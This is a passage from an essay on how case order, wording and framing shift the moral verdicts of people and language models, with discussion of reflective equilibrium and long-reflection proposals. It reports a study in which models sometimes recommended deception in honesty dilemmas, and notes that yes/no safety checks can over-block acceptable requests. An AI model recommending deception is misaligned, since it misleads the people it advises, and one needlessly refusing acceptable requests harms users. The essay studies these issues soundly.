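The closest parallel to the experiments on philosophers would be to give a model Switch and Push in the same conversation, varying the order, and compare its verdicts. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Most researchers start a new conversation for each question, so the order of the cases can't affect the verdicts. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), for example, reports inconsistency of up to 78 percent in the most extreme settings, even when the scenario and the ethical theory stay the same, but it compares answers to separate prompts.

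*Think Before You Lie* (2026) notes that its experiments do not show whether models' answers would shift if the dilemmas came in a sequence. It cites a 1968 finding that people judge a bad deed less severely after a worse one. That finding suggests people should judge Switch less harshly after Push, but in trolley experiments they judge it more harshly. The human evidence therefore does not support a single prediction about how models would shift if they respond as people do.

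The closest evidence is about how a model's own earlier answers affect its later ones. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) tested 22 models whose internal workings are open to researchers, using 3,600 pairs of questions. The first question might be whether chess is a sport, and the second whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong wrote "yes" or "no" into the conversation as if the model had given that answer to the first question, and measured how this changed the probability of "yes" to the second. The two versions of the conversation differed in a single token, so nothing else could explain a difference in that probability.

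The first answer affected the second in every model. Armstrong also located the influence inside the models. When a model processes a text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, and the choice between "yes" and "no" shifted those numbers in much the same direction whatever the topic. Removing that direction left at most 17 percent of the effect, while removing a random direction left most of it. But an earlier "yes" did not always make a later "yes" more likely. In one model, changing only the system prompt reversed the effect of the internal components that respond to the earlier answer.

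This resembles the wish for consistency that psychologists have proposed to explain case order effects in people. But Wiegmann and Okan found that people rate Switch lower after reading Push, even without giving a verdict on it. Armstrong varied only the answer, so the experiment cannot show whether reading a case is enough to influence a model. The questions were also mostly about facts or classification, and none were moral dilemmas.

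Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, studied the order of evidence within a single case. They had GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 rate the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10 in six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one passage suggesting guilt and another suggesting innocence. In an earlier study with the same cases, people, including judges and prosecutors, gave higher ratings when the incriminating passage came last. GPT-4o also showed a robust order effect, and GPT-5.2 a weaker one. Asking for a rating halfway through also changed GPT-4o's final rating, but the pattern differed from that in people. Instructions that stressed legal expertise or careful deliberation did not reliably remove these effects.

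Hosseini and colleagues come closest to testing for order effects across several moral questions in one conversation. They asked 12 models, some with and without reasoning, their questions in a continuous conversation, as a human participant would meet them, and then repeated the experiment with each question in isolation. The main results were the same. That is mildly reassuring, but they did not reverse the order of the cases, and two orders can have opposite effects that cancel out in an average.

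A researcher could easily test for order effects directly by giving a model Push and then Switch, or Switch and then Push, many times each. Collecting the verdicts in free text would keep the wording of answer options from affecting them. Leaving out the model's verdict on Push in some conversations would show whether the case alone has an effect. Asking about Switch again at the end would show whether both orders lead to the same final view. However, the trolley problem is almost certainly in the models' training data, so they may repeat a familiar answer, as Rini suspected philosophers did. New cases with the same structure would be a better test.

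### Unstable values or a faulty way of asking?

Researchers disagree about what the shifts show. Oh and Demberg infer that the models cannot reason about moral dilemmas. Huang argues that a yes-or-no question distorts the judgment it is supposed to measure, and that better questions can recover it. Himmelreich describes a similar choice between two readings, that a model has a stable disposition that some prompts obscure, or that it has no such disposition and constructs a new answer for each prompt. Himmelreich thinks the trolley data cannot show which is right.

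Huang's explanation of yes-no bias and label effects is better. If these shifts reflected unstable values, we would expect free-text verdicts to agree less with the graded questions and balanced pairs. The flips are also most common when a model is nearly undecided, and many disappear when the choice is easy. Oh and Demberg themselves found that models answered accurately across prompts when one option killed people and the other killed nobody.

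But faulty questions cannot explain every shift. The order of the evidence changed GPT-4o's ratings of guilt even on a scale with no "yes" or "no", and verdicts on the Reddit posts changed when only the way the story was told changed. Huang did not vary the stories, so the stable stance found in free text may apply to only one telling of a dilemma.

Wasson and colleagues also show that averaging can mislead. When they averaged each model's choices over all six sets and both orders, four of the five models produced a clear ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, that ranking matched none of the individual sets. The stories varied greatly in severity, so a model could reasonably rank the principles differently from one to another, and an average would hide that. Huang's averaging seems less open to this problem because it covers different ways of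 asking about one dilemma, and Huang checks the result against other measurements.

Wasson and colleagues connect their test to the distinction between moral performance and moral competence in *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (Haas and colleagues, 2026). Moral performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence means producing them in response to the morally relevant considerations. A model that always chose Case 1 in Takemoto's scenarios would have performed well on saving the larger group without responding to the number of lives. Flip tests help distinguish the two because they vary something irrelevant and keep the relevant facts the same.

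Passing such a test does not prove competence, as Wasson and colleagues point out, since a model could order its choices consistently by some morally irrelevant feature. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers trained a model with rewards for its moral arguments, and the share of verdicts that changed when they reversed the options fell from 14.3 to 6.6 percent. But when the two sides of a conflict each told the story in turn, the trained model still sided with both narrators in 44.0 percent of cases, compared with 45.3 percent before training. Showing the untrained model four carefully chosen examples worked better, reducing the share of changed verdicts to 2.1 percent and the share of cases in which it sided with both narrators to 26.8 percent.

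Haas and colleagues also argue that a model with many users should accommodate several sets of moral commitments instead of holding only one. If so, its verdicts should sometimes vary, for instance when two users accept different principles. Their argument cannot justify a verdict that depends on the order of the options, because the order is not evidence of the user's commitments.

Huang mentions safety checks and automated judges that require a yes or no answer. If the question is "Is this acceptable?" and the model leans towards "no", the system will block some acceptable requests, whatever the model would say in its own words. A developer can remove that error by asking for free text, but this will not help if the verdict depends on who tells the story. Collecting free-text verdicts on van Nuenen and Sachdeva's retold posts would show how much of the 24.3 percent flip rate comes from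 the answer format and how much from the change of narrator.

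## Does long reflection remove early accidents or build on them?

Most experiments on order and wording record verdicts that people or models reach within minutes, but philosophers defend conclusions that took them years, and some proposals for humanity's future rely on much longer reflection. If further thought corrects a verdict that depended on which case came first, the accident does little harm. But if people build principles on that verdict, its influence can last after they have forgotten how they reached it.

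### Two reasoners and the same cases

Suppose Ada and Ben have never thought about trolleys. Ada reads Switch first and approves of throwing the switch. She then reads Push, condemns pushing, and looks for a principle that explains the difference. The Doctrine of the Double Effect does, so she adopts it. Ben reads Push first and condemns pushing. When he turns to Switch, he mostly notices that throwing the switch kills someone, so he condemns it just as strongly. He sees no difference for the Doctrine to explain, so he rejects it.

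Both then read Loop, the version of Switch in which the rescue depends on the trolley hitting the one person. Ada notices this, condemns turning the trolley, and concludes that the Doctrine is right about another case. Ben condemns it too, as he did in Switch, and concludes that the difference between a means and a side effect is again irrelevant. Although they agree about Loop, Ada is now more confident in the Doctrine and Ben is more confident in rejecting it.

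Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in 2012 that order led philosophers to different principles, but they did not find this effect in 2015, so it is uncertain how often it occurs. The example shows what could happen afterwards if it does.

A simple rule can show when Ada and Ben will come to agree. It is an illustration and does not come from data on how people think. It treats a starting opinion as if it were worth four cases:

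confidence in the Doctrine = (4 × starting confidence + later cases that support it) / (4 + all later cases)

Ada starts at 0.8 and Ben at 0.2. Suppose that of every ten later cases, three clearly support the Doctrine, three clearly count against it, and four are ambiguous, as Loop was. If Ada and Ben judge the ambiguous cases without thinking of the Doctrine, suppose each counts half of them as support, for a total of five cases in ten. If they let their current view of the Doctrine decide, Ada counts seven in ten as support and Ben counts three.

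| Later cases | Ada, judging afresh | Ben, judging afresh | Ada, guided by her view | Ben, guided by his view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

If they judge each case afresh, their starting point matters less and less, because it never counts for more than four cases. The order of the later cases does not matter either, since the rule only counts them. If their existing views guide their judgments, they still disagree after a thousand shared cases, even though both considered every case and adjusted their confidence each time.

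Under the second policy, the timing of counterexamples also matters. If the first three of the later cases were all clear counterexamples, Ada's confidence would fall to 3.2/7, or 0.46. She would then lean against the Doctrine and start reading ambiguous cases as Ben does. The same three counterexamples after 80 mixed cases would lower her confidence only from 0.70 to 0.68.

Even a reasoner guided by a principle can give it up, given enough clear evidence against it. Let *s* be the share of cases that clearly support the Doctrine and *a* the share that are ambiguous. Ada's confidence tends towards *s* + *a* and Ben's towards *s*, so their disagreement lasts only if *s* < ½ < *s* + *a*. If seven cases in ten clearly counted against the Doctrine, Ada could count at most three in ten in its favour and would eventually abandon it. The effects of early accidents should therefore last longest on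 questions where many cases are ambiguous, such as the trolley problem.

### Can reflective equilibrium correct its starting point?

Defenders of reflective equilibrium can reply that Ada is not following the method properly if she lets the Doctrine decide every unclear case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even the judgments that Rawls called initial "fixed points" remain open to revision and have no special foundation. In the wide version of the method, Ada must also weigh rival principles, so she would have to take Ben's view seriously. She could also consider the research on case order, which is evidence about how she came to approve of throwing the switch.

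This reply shows that Ada may reconsider, but not that she will come to agree with Ben, since the method lets her give up either a verdict or a principle when they conflict. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter 2023) discusses Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath's objection that people with different starting points can follow the method perfectly and still reach different equilibria. Kelly and McGrath suggest that a good method should bring careful inquirers closer together over time.

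Baumgaertner and Lassiter used a simulation to argue that people may diverge even when they start from the same point. Ten simulated agents each tried to make one principle fit a set of cases. Each case was a string of yes-or-no features, and a principle consisted of a central case and a limit on how much other cases could differ from it. Five features allow 32 cases and 128 principles, excluding principles that accept or reject every case. Some cases came with an intuition. When an intuition conflicted with the principle, the agent could change the central case, change the limit, discard the intuition or postpone the case.

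Agents who began with different principles ended in nearly ten different equilibria on average. Agents who began with the same principle and intuitions could also diverge, because they sometimes resolved a conflict in different ways and each choice restricted the later ones. They diverged more when they read the cases in different orders, and also when they had more intuitions, since each intuition was another possible source of conflict. The agents came close to agreement only when they shared almost everything, including the starting principle, the usual way of resolving conflicts, the order of the cases and a ranking of which features mattered most.

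This result is less damaging to reflective equilibrium than it seems, because an agent never reconsidered a case once it had accepted or rejected it, and later changes to its principle had to respect that decision. Baumgaertner and Lassiter defend this assumption as a simplification that helps each agent reach an equilibrium, and they expect real people to find agreement harder. But it also removes the main safeguard that defenders of reflective equilibrium rely on, the freedom to return to Switch and change one's mind. The simulation therefore shows that early choices persist when nobody reconsiders them, but not how far people would diverge if they did.

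Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun built a different model, in which agents consider all the cases together and can revise any commitment. The agents prefer simple theories that explain a lot, but they also prefer to stay close to their initial commitments. The simulations give defenders more support, because pairs of agents tend to become somewhat more alike, although many still reach different equilibria.

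Some defenders accept that there may be several equilibria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents reflective equilibrium as an account of what justifies a belief, not what makes it true. On this view, both Ada and Ben could be justified even if one of them is wrong. This position is consistent, but it gives Ada little reason to think that reflection has brought her closer to the truth. If she learns that reading two stories in the opposite order would have led her to Ben's view, she has a reason to doubt her own.

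### Proposals that rely on long reflection

The same problem affects proposals to let extended reflection settle what humanity should do. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) suggests that a superintelligent AI should work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. Yudkowsky starts with a simple mistake. If Fred asks for box A because he wrongly believes that it contains a diamond, which is actually in box B, then in a sense he wants box B. Yudkowsky extends this idea to moral questions, where the better-informed Fred may be very different from the present one.

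Yudkowsky recognizes that such predictions can fail. He uses "spread" for extrapolated wishes that are unpredictable or random, and "muddle" for ones that contradict themselves. He says the AI should act where people's extrapolated wishes converge and leave options open where humanity's course is unpredictable. If the AI extrapolated Ada's wishes before she had read any trolley case, it might find that she would adopt the Doctrine in some possible futures and reject it in others. Because of this spread, it would not rely on either answer.

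But the AI might detect no such spread if it began with Ada as she is now. If she interprets new cases in light of the Doctrine, she may keep it in nearly all her possible futures. The AI could then use spread to detect accidents that could still happen to her, but not the one that already has. Comparing her with Ben would help, because the AI would see that their extrapolated wishes differ. The comparison would not help if almost everyone had been through the same accident.

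Yudkowsky also discusses path dependence in the design of the AI itself, since the AI's first definition of what people want would help determine how it improved that definition. Different starting definitions might converge, or they might lead to different "self-consistent attractors", each of which is best by its own standard. He is willing to accept any of them if the result is a good place to live, and he admits that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window could affect the outcome. However, whether people think a place is good to live in depends on their view of what is good, and that view may also depend on the path.

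Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later description of the proposal, says that the AI would act to the extent that most existing people, once extrapolated, would predictably want the same things. For example, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips but disagree about much else. This makes the proposal less vulnerable to accidents that differ from person to person, but it also gives the AI little guidance on questions such as whether the Doctrine is true.

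The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill want humanity to do the reflecting itself. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord imagines a "long reflection" in which people, having made themselves safe from extinction and similar catastrophes, would work out what kind of future is best before doing anything irreversible. He hopes they would reach conclusions that stand up permanently, not just ones that please the people alive at the time.

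MacAskill gives more attention to historical accident in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He argues that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable, and that a future society could lock in whatever values it happened to hold. He therefore favours a "morally exploratory" world where many moral views can survive and compete. Paradoxically, he notes, preventing anyone from making their values permanent may require making some institutions permanent, such as protections for open debate. In the trolley example, this policy would keep Ben's view available even if most people had read Switch first. That seems a better safeguard than reflection by one group, but open competition need not favour the truest view, since some ideas spread because they are appealing or useful to powerful people.

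According to one theory, people should value what they would value if they were fully informed and had reflected well. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions whether each person has a single ideal version whose values could serve as this standard. Two versions of the same person might read all the same books and still end up with different values because they read them in different orders.

Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no false statements but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who knows this may regard the book as brainwashing, but after reading it will think that it revealed the truth. People can therefore too easily approve of the process of reflection that shaped them. Ada may find nothing wrong with how she handled a thousand cases, because she judges her reasoning by the principle that guided it.

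Carlsmith considers the reply that different routes of reflection might converge, or at least agree on a good deal. For example, few of a person's plausible ideal selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, so partial agreement can rule some options out. But he doubts that it can replace an objective standard, and he concludes that people must in the end take responsibility for choosing among their possible values.

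### What more deliberation has changed in experiments

No experiment has followed people through decades of reflection, and the evidence from shorter periods is weak. In *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* (2012), Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene reported that people gave more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas if they first took the Cognitive Reflection Test. In a second experiment, people read a story about consensual sex between adult siblings, with a strong or a weak argument that it was morally acceptable. The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one only if they had time to think, which was encouraging for defenders of reflection.

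These results have not replicated well. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports two preregistered replications of the second experiment, with 347 and 717 Czech students. Some students had no time to reflect on the argument and others had two minutes. In the first replication, neither the time nor the strength of the argument affected how acceptable they found the siblings' behaviour. In the second, the strong argument had a very small effect, which was the same with or without time to think. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, the replication database entry for the original paper, lists two further failed replications. In at least one of them, taking the reflection test first did not make people's answers more utilitarian.

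Reflection may also favour other considerations. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports a study in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms but not to consequences. None of these studies tested whether reflection reduces case order effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman did, and found no reduction when participants were told to reflect and waited at least 15 seconds.

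People do change their verdicts when shown a counterargument. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 56 younger and 74 older adults to judge Switch and Push, then showed them an argument from ChatGPT against whichever verdict they had given. In response, 32 percent reversed their verdict on Switch and 37 percent on Push. Participants who were less confident or found the decision harder were more likely to reverse theirs.

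This is some evidence that first verdicts are not permanent. Even verdicts on Push changed, although reading Switch first hardly affects them. But everyone received a counterargument, so the study does not show how many people would have changed their answers without one. The arguments also opposed whichever verdict a person had given, so they urged some people towards approval and others towards disapproval, and at most one of these directions can be towards the truth. If people tend to accept the last argument they hear, a longer debate might only make their verdicts depend on that argument instead of on the first case they read.

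Longer reasoning has a clearer effect on language models, but it may not work by improving their arguments. *Think Before You Lie* presented models with dilemmas in which being honest meant giving something up, such as whether to correct a manager who praises you for a colleague's work if doing so would lose you a raise. Six openly available models answered either at once or after reasoning for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences. They recommended honesty more often after reasoning, and generally more often the longer they reasoned.

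The researchers then removed the conclusion from the reasoning of one of these models and asked another model to predict the answer. The second model was right about 97 percent of the time when the answer was honest, but only 53 percent of the time when it was deceptive, about as good as guessing. Deceptive answers also often became honest when the researchers reworded the dilemma or ran the model again, whereas honest answers rarely changed. The researchers suggest that reasoning moves a model towards its more stable answers, and that this effect is partly independent of the reasoning's content.

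If the researchers are right, reasoning can remove one kind of accident and leave another in place. A chance wording in the prompt may matter less after 64 sentences of reasoning, but the stable answer the model settles on depends on its training. Reasoning also changed different models from deception to honesty on different dilemmas. The average overlap between two models' sets of dilemmas was 0.17, where 1 would mean identical sets. The researchers think this may reflect peculiarities of each model's training. In this experiment the stable answer was usually the honest one, but reasoning could also move a model towards a stable answer that is wrong.

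### Reflecting in several orders

A reasoner who suspects an early accident can work through the same cases in several orders and keep only the verdicts that are the same in every order. Ada can try to imagine how Switch would seem to someone who had just read Push, but she cannot forget that she has read Switch. A model can start a new conversation for each order, so this method works better for models than for people. Groups of people can approximate it if different members begin with different cases and reach their conclusions before comparing them.

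Five cases can be presented in 120 orders and ten in more than 3.6 million, so researchers would have to test a random sample. They should also not require a model to give the same verdict every time. If a model has a 2 percent chance of giving a different answer at random on any run, there is only a 13 percent chance that it will give its usual verdict 100 times in a row. It would be better to compare how often the model gives each verdict when a case comes early and when it comes late.

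Telling a model to ignore the presentation is not enough. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, rewrote medical, legal and personal dilemmas to emphasize different values, different time spans or more vivid details. On average, this changed 28.6 percent of the verdicts of three small open models. Simple instructions meant to stabilize the models' decisions made the models more sensitive to the rewriting. Some of the changed verdicts were not due to framing, since plain paraphrases also changed many verdicts. Some rewritings may also have changed more than the wording. One example describes the same post first as containing "harmful ideology" and then as a contested idea that opens a debate, which a reader could reasonably take as different information.

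Even a well-designed test covers only the cases it includes. People's judgments of Push seem stable if the only other case is Switch, but not if they first judge Wiegmann and Meyer's version with several worse options. A philosopher who never thought of that version would wrongly conclude that the verdict on Push stays the same in every order. Changing the order within a conversation also doesn't reveal accidents in a model's training, or in the upbringing that a group of people share.

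Suppose Ada and Ben use the remedy and set aside their verdicts on Switch but keep their condemnation of Push. That condemnation fits the Doctrine of the Double Effect, but it also fits a rule against ever killing one person to save others. It is more secure than the verdicts they set aside, but it doesn't help them choose between the two principles. If reading Push first had drawn Ben's attention to a good reason against throwing the switch, they might also lose what he had learned. A better policy is to treat a verdict that shifts as a reason to look for arguments on both sides, and to postpone adopting a principle until they have judged the cases in more than one order. Under the illustrative rule, this would keep their views of the Doctrine from deciding the ambiguous cases.

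A verdict can also stay the same in every order for bad reasons. Yudkowsky points out that even most American abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and they would probably have done so whatever they had considered first. The remedy removes only judgments that depend on order, so it can easily leave in place a prejudice that everyone shares.

### When agreement is weak evidence

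Agreement between many reasoners seems to offer a further check, but its value depends on how they came to agree. Suppose ten people each have a 60 percent chance of judging Switch correctly, and all say that one may throw the switch. If they judge independently, each verdict multiplies the odds that throwing it is permissible by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so ten verdicts raise even odds to about 58 to 1.

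Now suppose the ten verdicts come from copies of one model that started with the same case, and the copies would all give the same answer whether it was right or wrong. Ten verdicts then give no more evidence than one, and the odds are only 1.5 to 1. Real copies sometimes give different answers, so the true odds may be a little higher. A debate between copies could correct a slip in one copy's reasoning, but it is unlikely to correct an assumption that training gave them all, since no copy has a reason to question it.

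People trained in one tradition may have met the trolley cases in the same order, even though they are not copies of one another. Baumgaertner and Lassiter say that when a teacher tells students which analysis of a thought experiment is most widely accepted, the students may adjust their intuitions or principles to fit it. In their simulation, agents who agreed usually had similar histories, and they warn that agreement between real people may likewise reveal more about their shared history than about the subject. Agreement between Ada and Ben that Push is wrong is better evidence than agreement between two people who both read Switch first. It is still far from conclusive, because Ada and Ben may share an aversion to pushing people that has nothing to do with whether pushing them is wrong.

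Yudkowsky's proposal makes independent agreement harder to achieve, because the AI would predict what people would want after growing up further together and influencing each other. He has a reason for this, since people do form their values together, and he uses agreement mainly to decide when the AI may act. But agreement reached this way would be weaker evidence that the values are correct than agreement people reached separately.

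### Fewer biases, better judgment?

A reasoner who reaches the same verdict in every order and wording may still judge badly. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, argue that developers who remove biases from language models make the questionable assumptions that biases never help and that a model without biases is neutral. A shortcut that causes mistakes in a laboratory may work well in everyday life, and its value can differ between situations and groups of people. Removing a bias also isn't neutral. For example, if a self-driving car must either hit three pedestrians or turn and hit one, neither a preference for inaction nor a policy of turning is neutral, so anyone who corrects the preference has to decide what the car should do instead.

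Their first point does little to defend case order effects or option order effects in models. Nobody has shown that preferring the first answer helps a model, and Huang's paired questions can cancel a bias towards "yes" or "no" without anyone having to decide whether to throw the switch. The second point applies more widely, because someone has to choose which verdict a consistent model should give. If throwing the switch is permissible, a model that condemns it whatever the order or wording is always wrong. In either order, most people in Lanteri and colleagues' experiment would then be right, even though some of their verdicts depended on the order.
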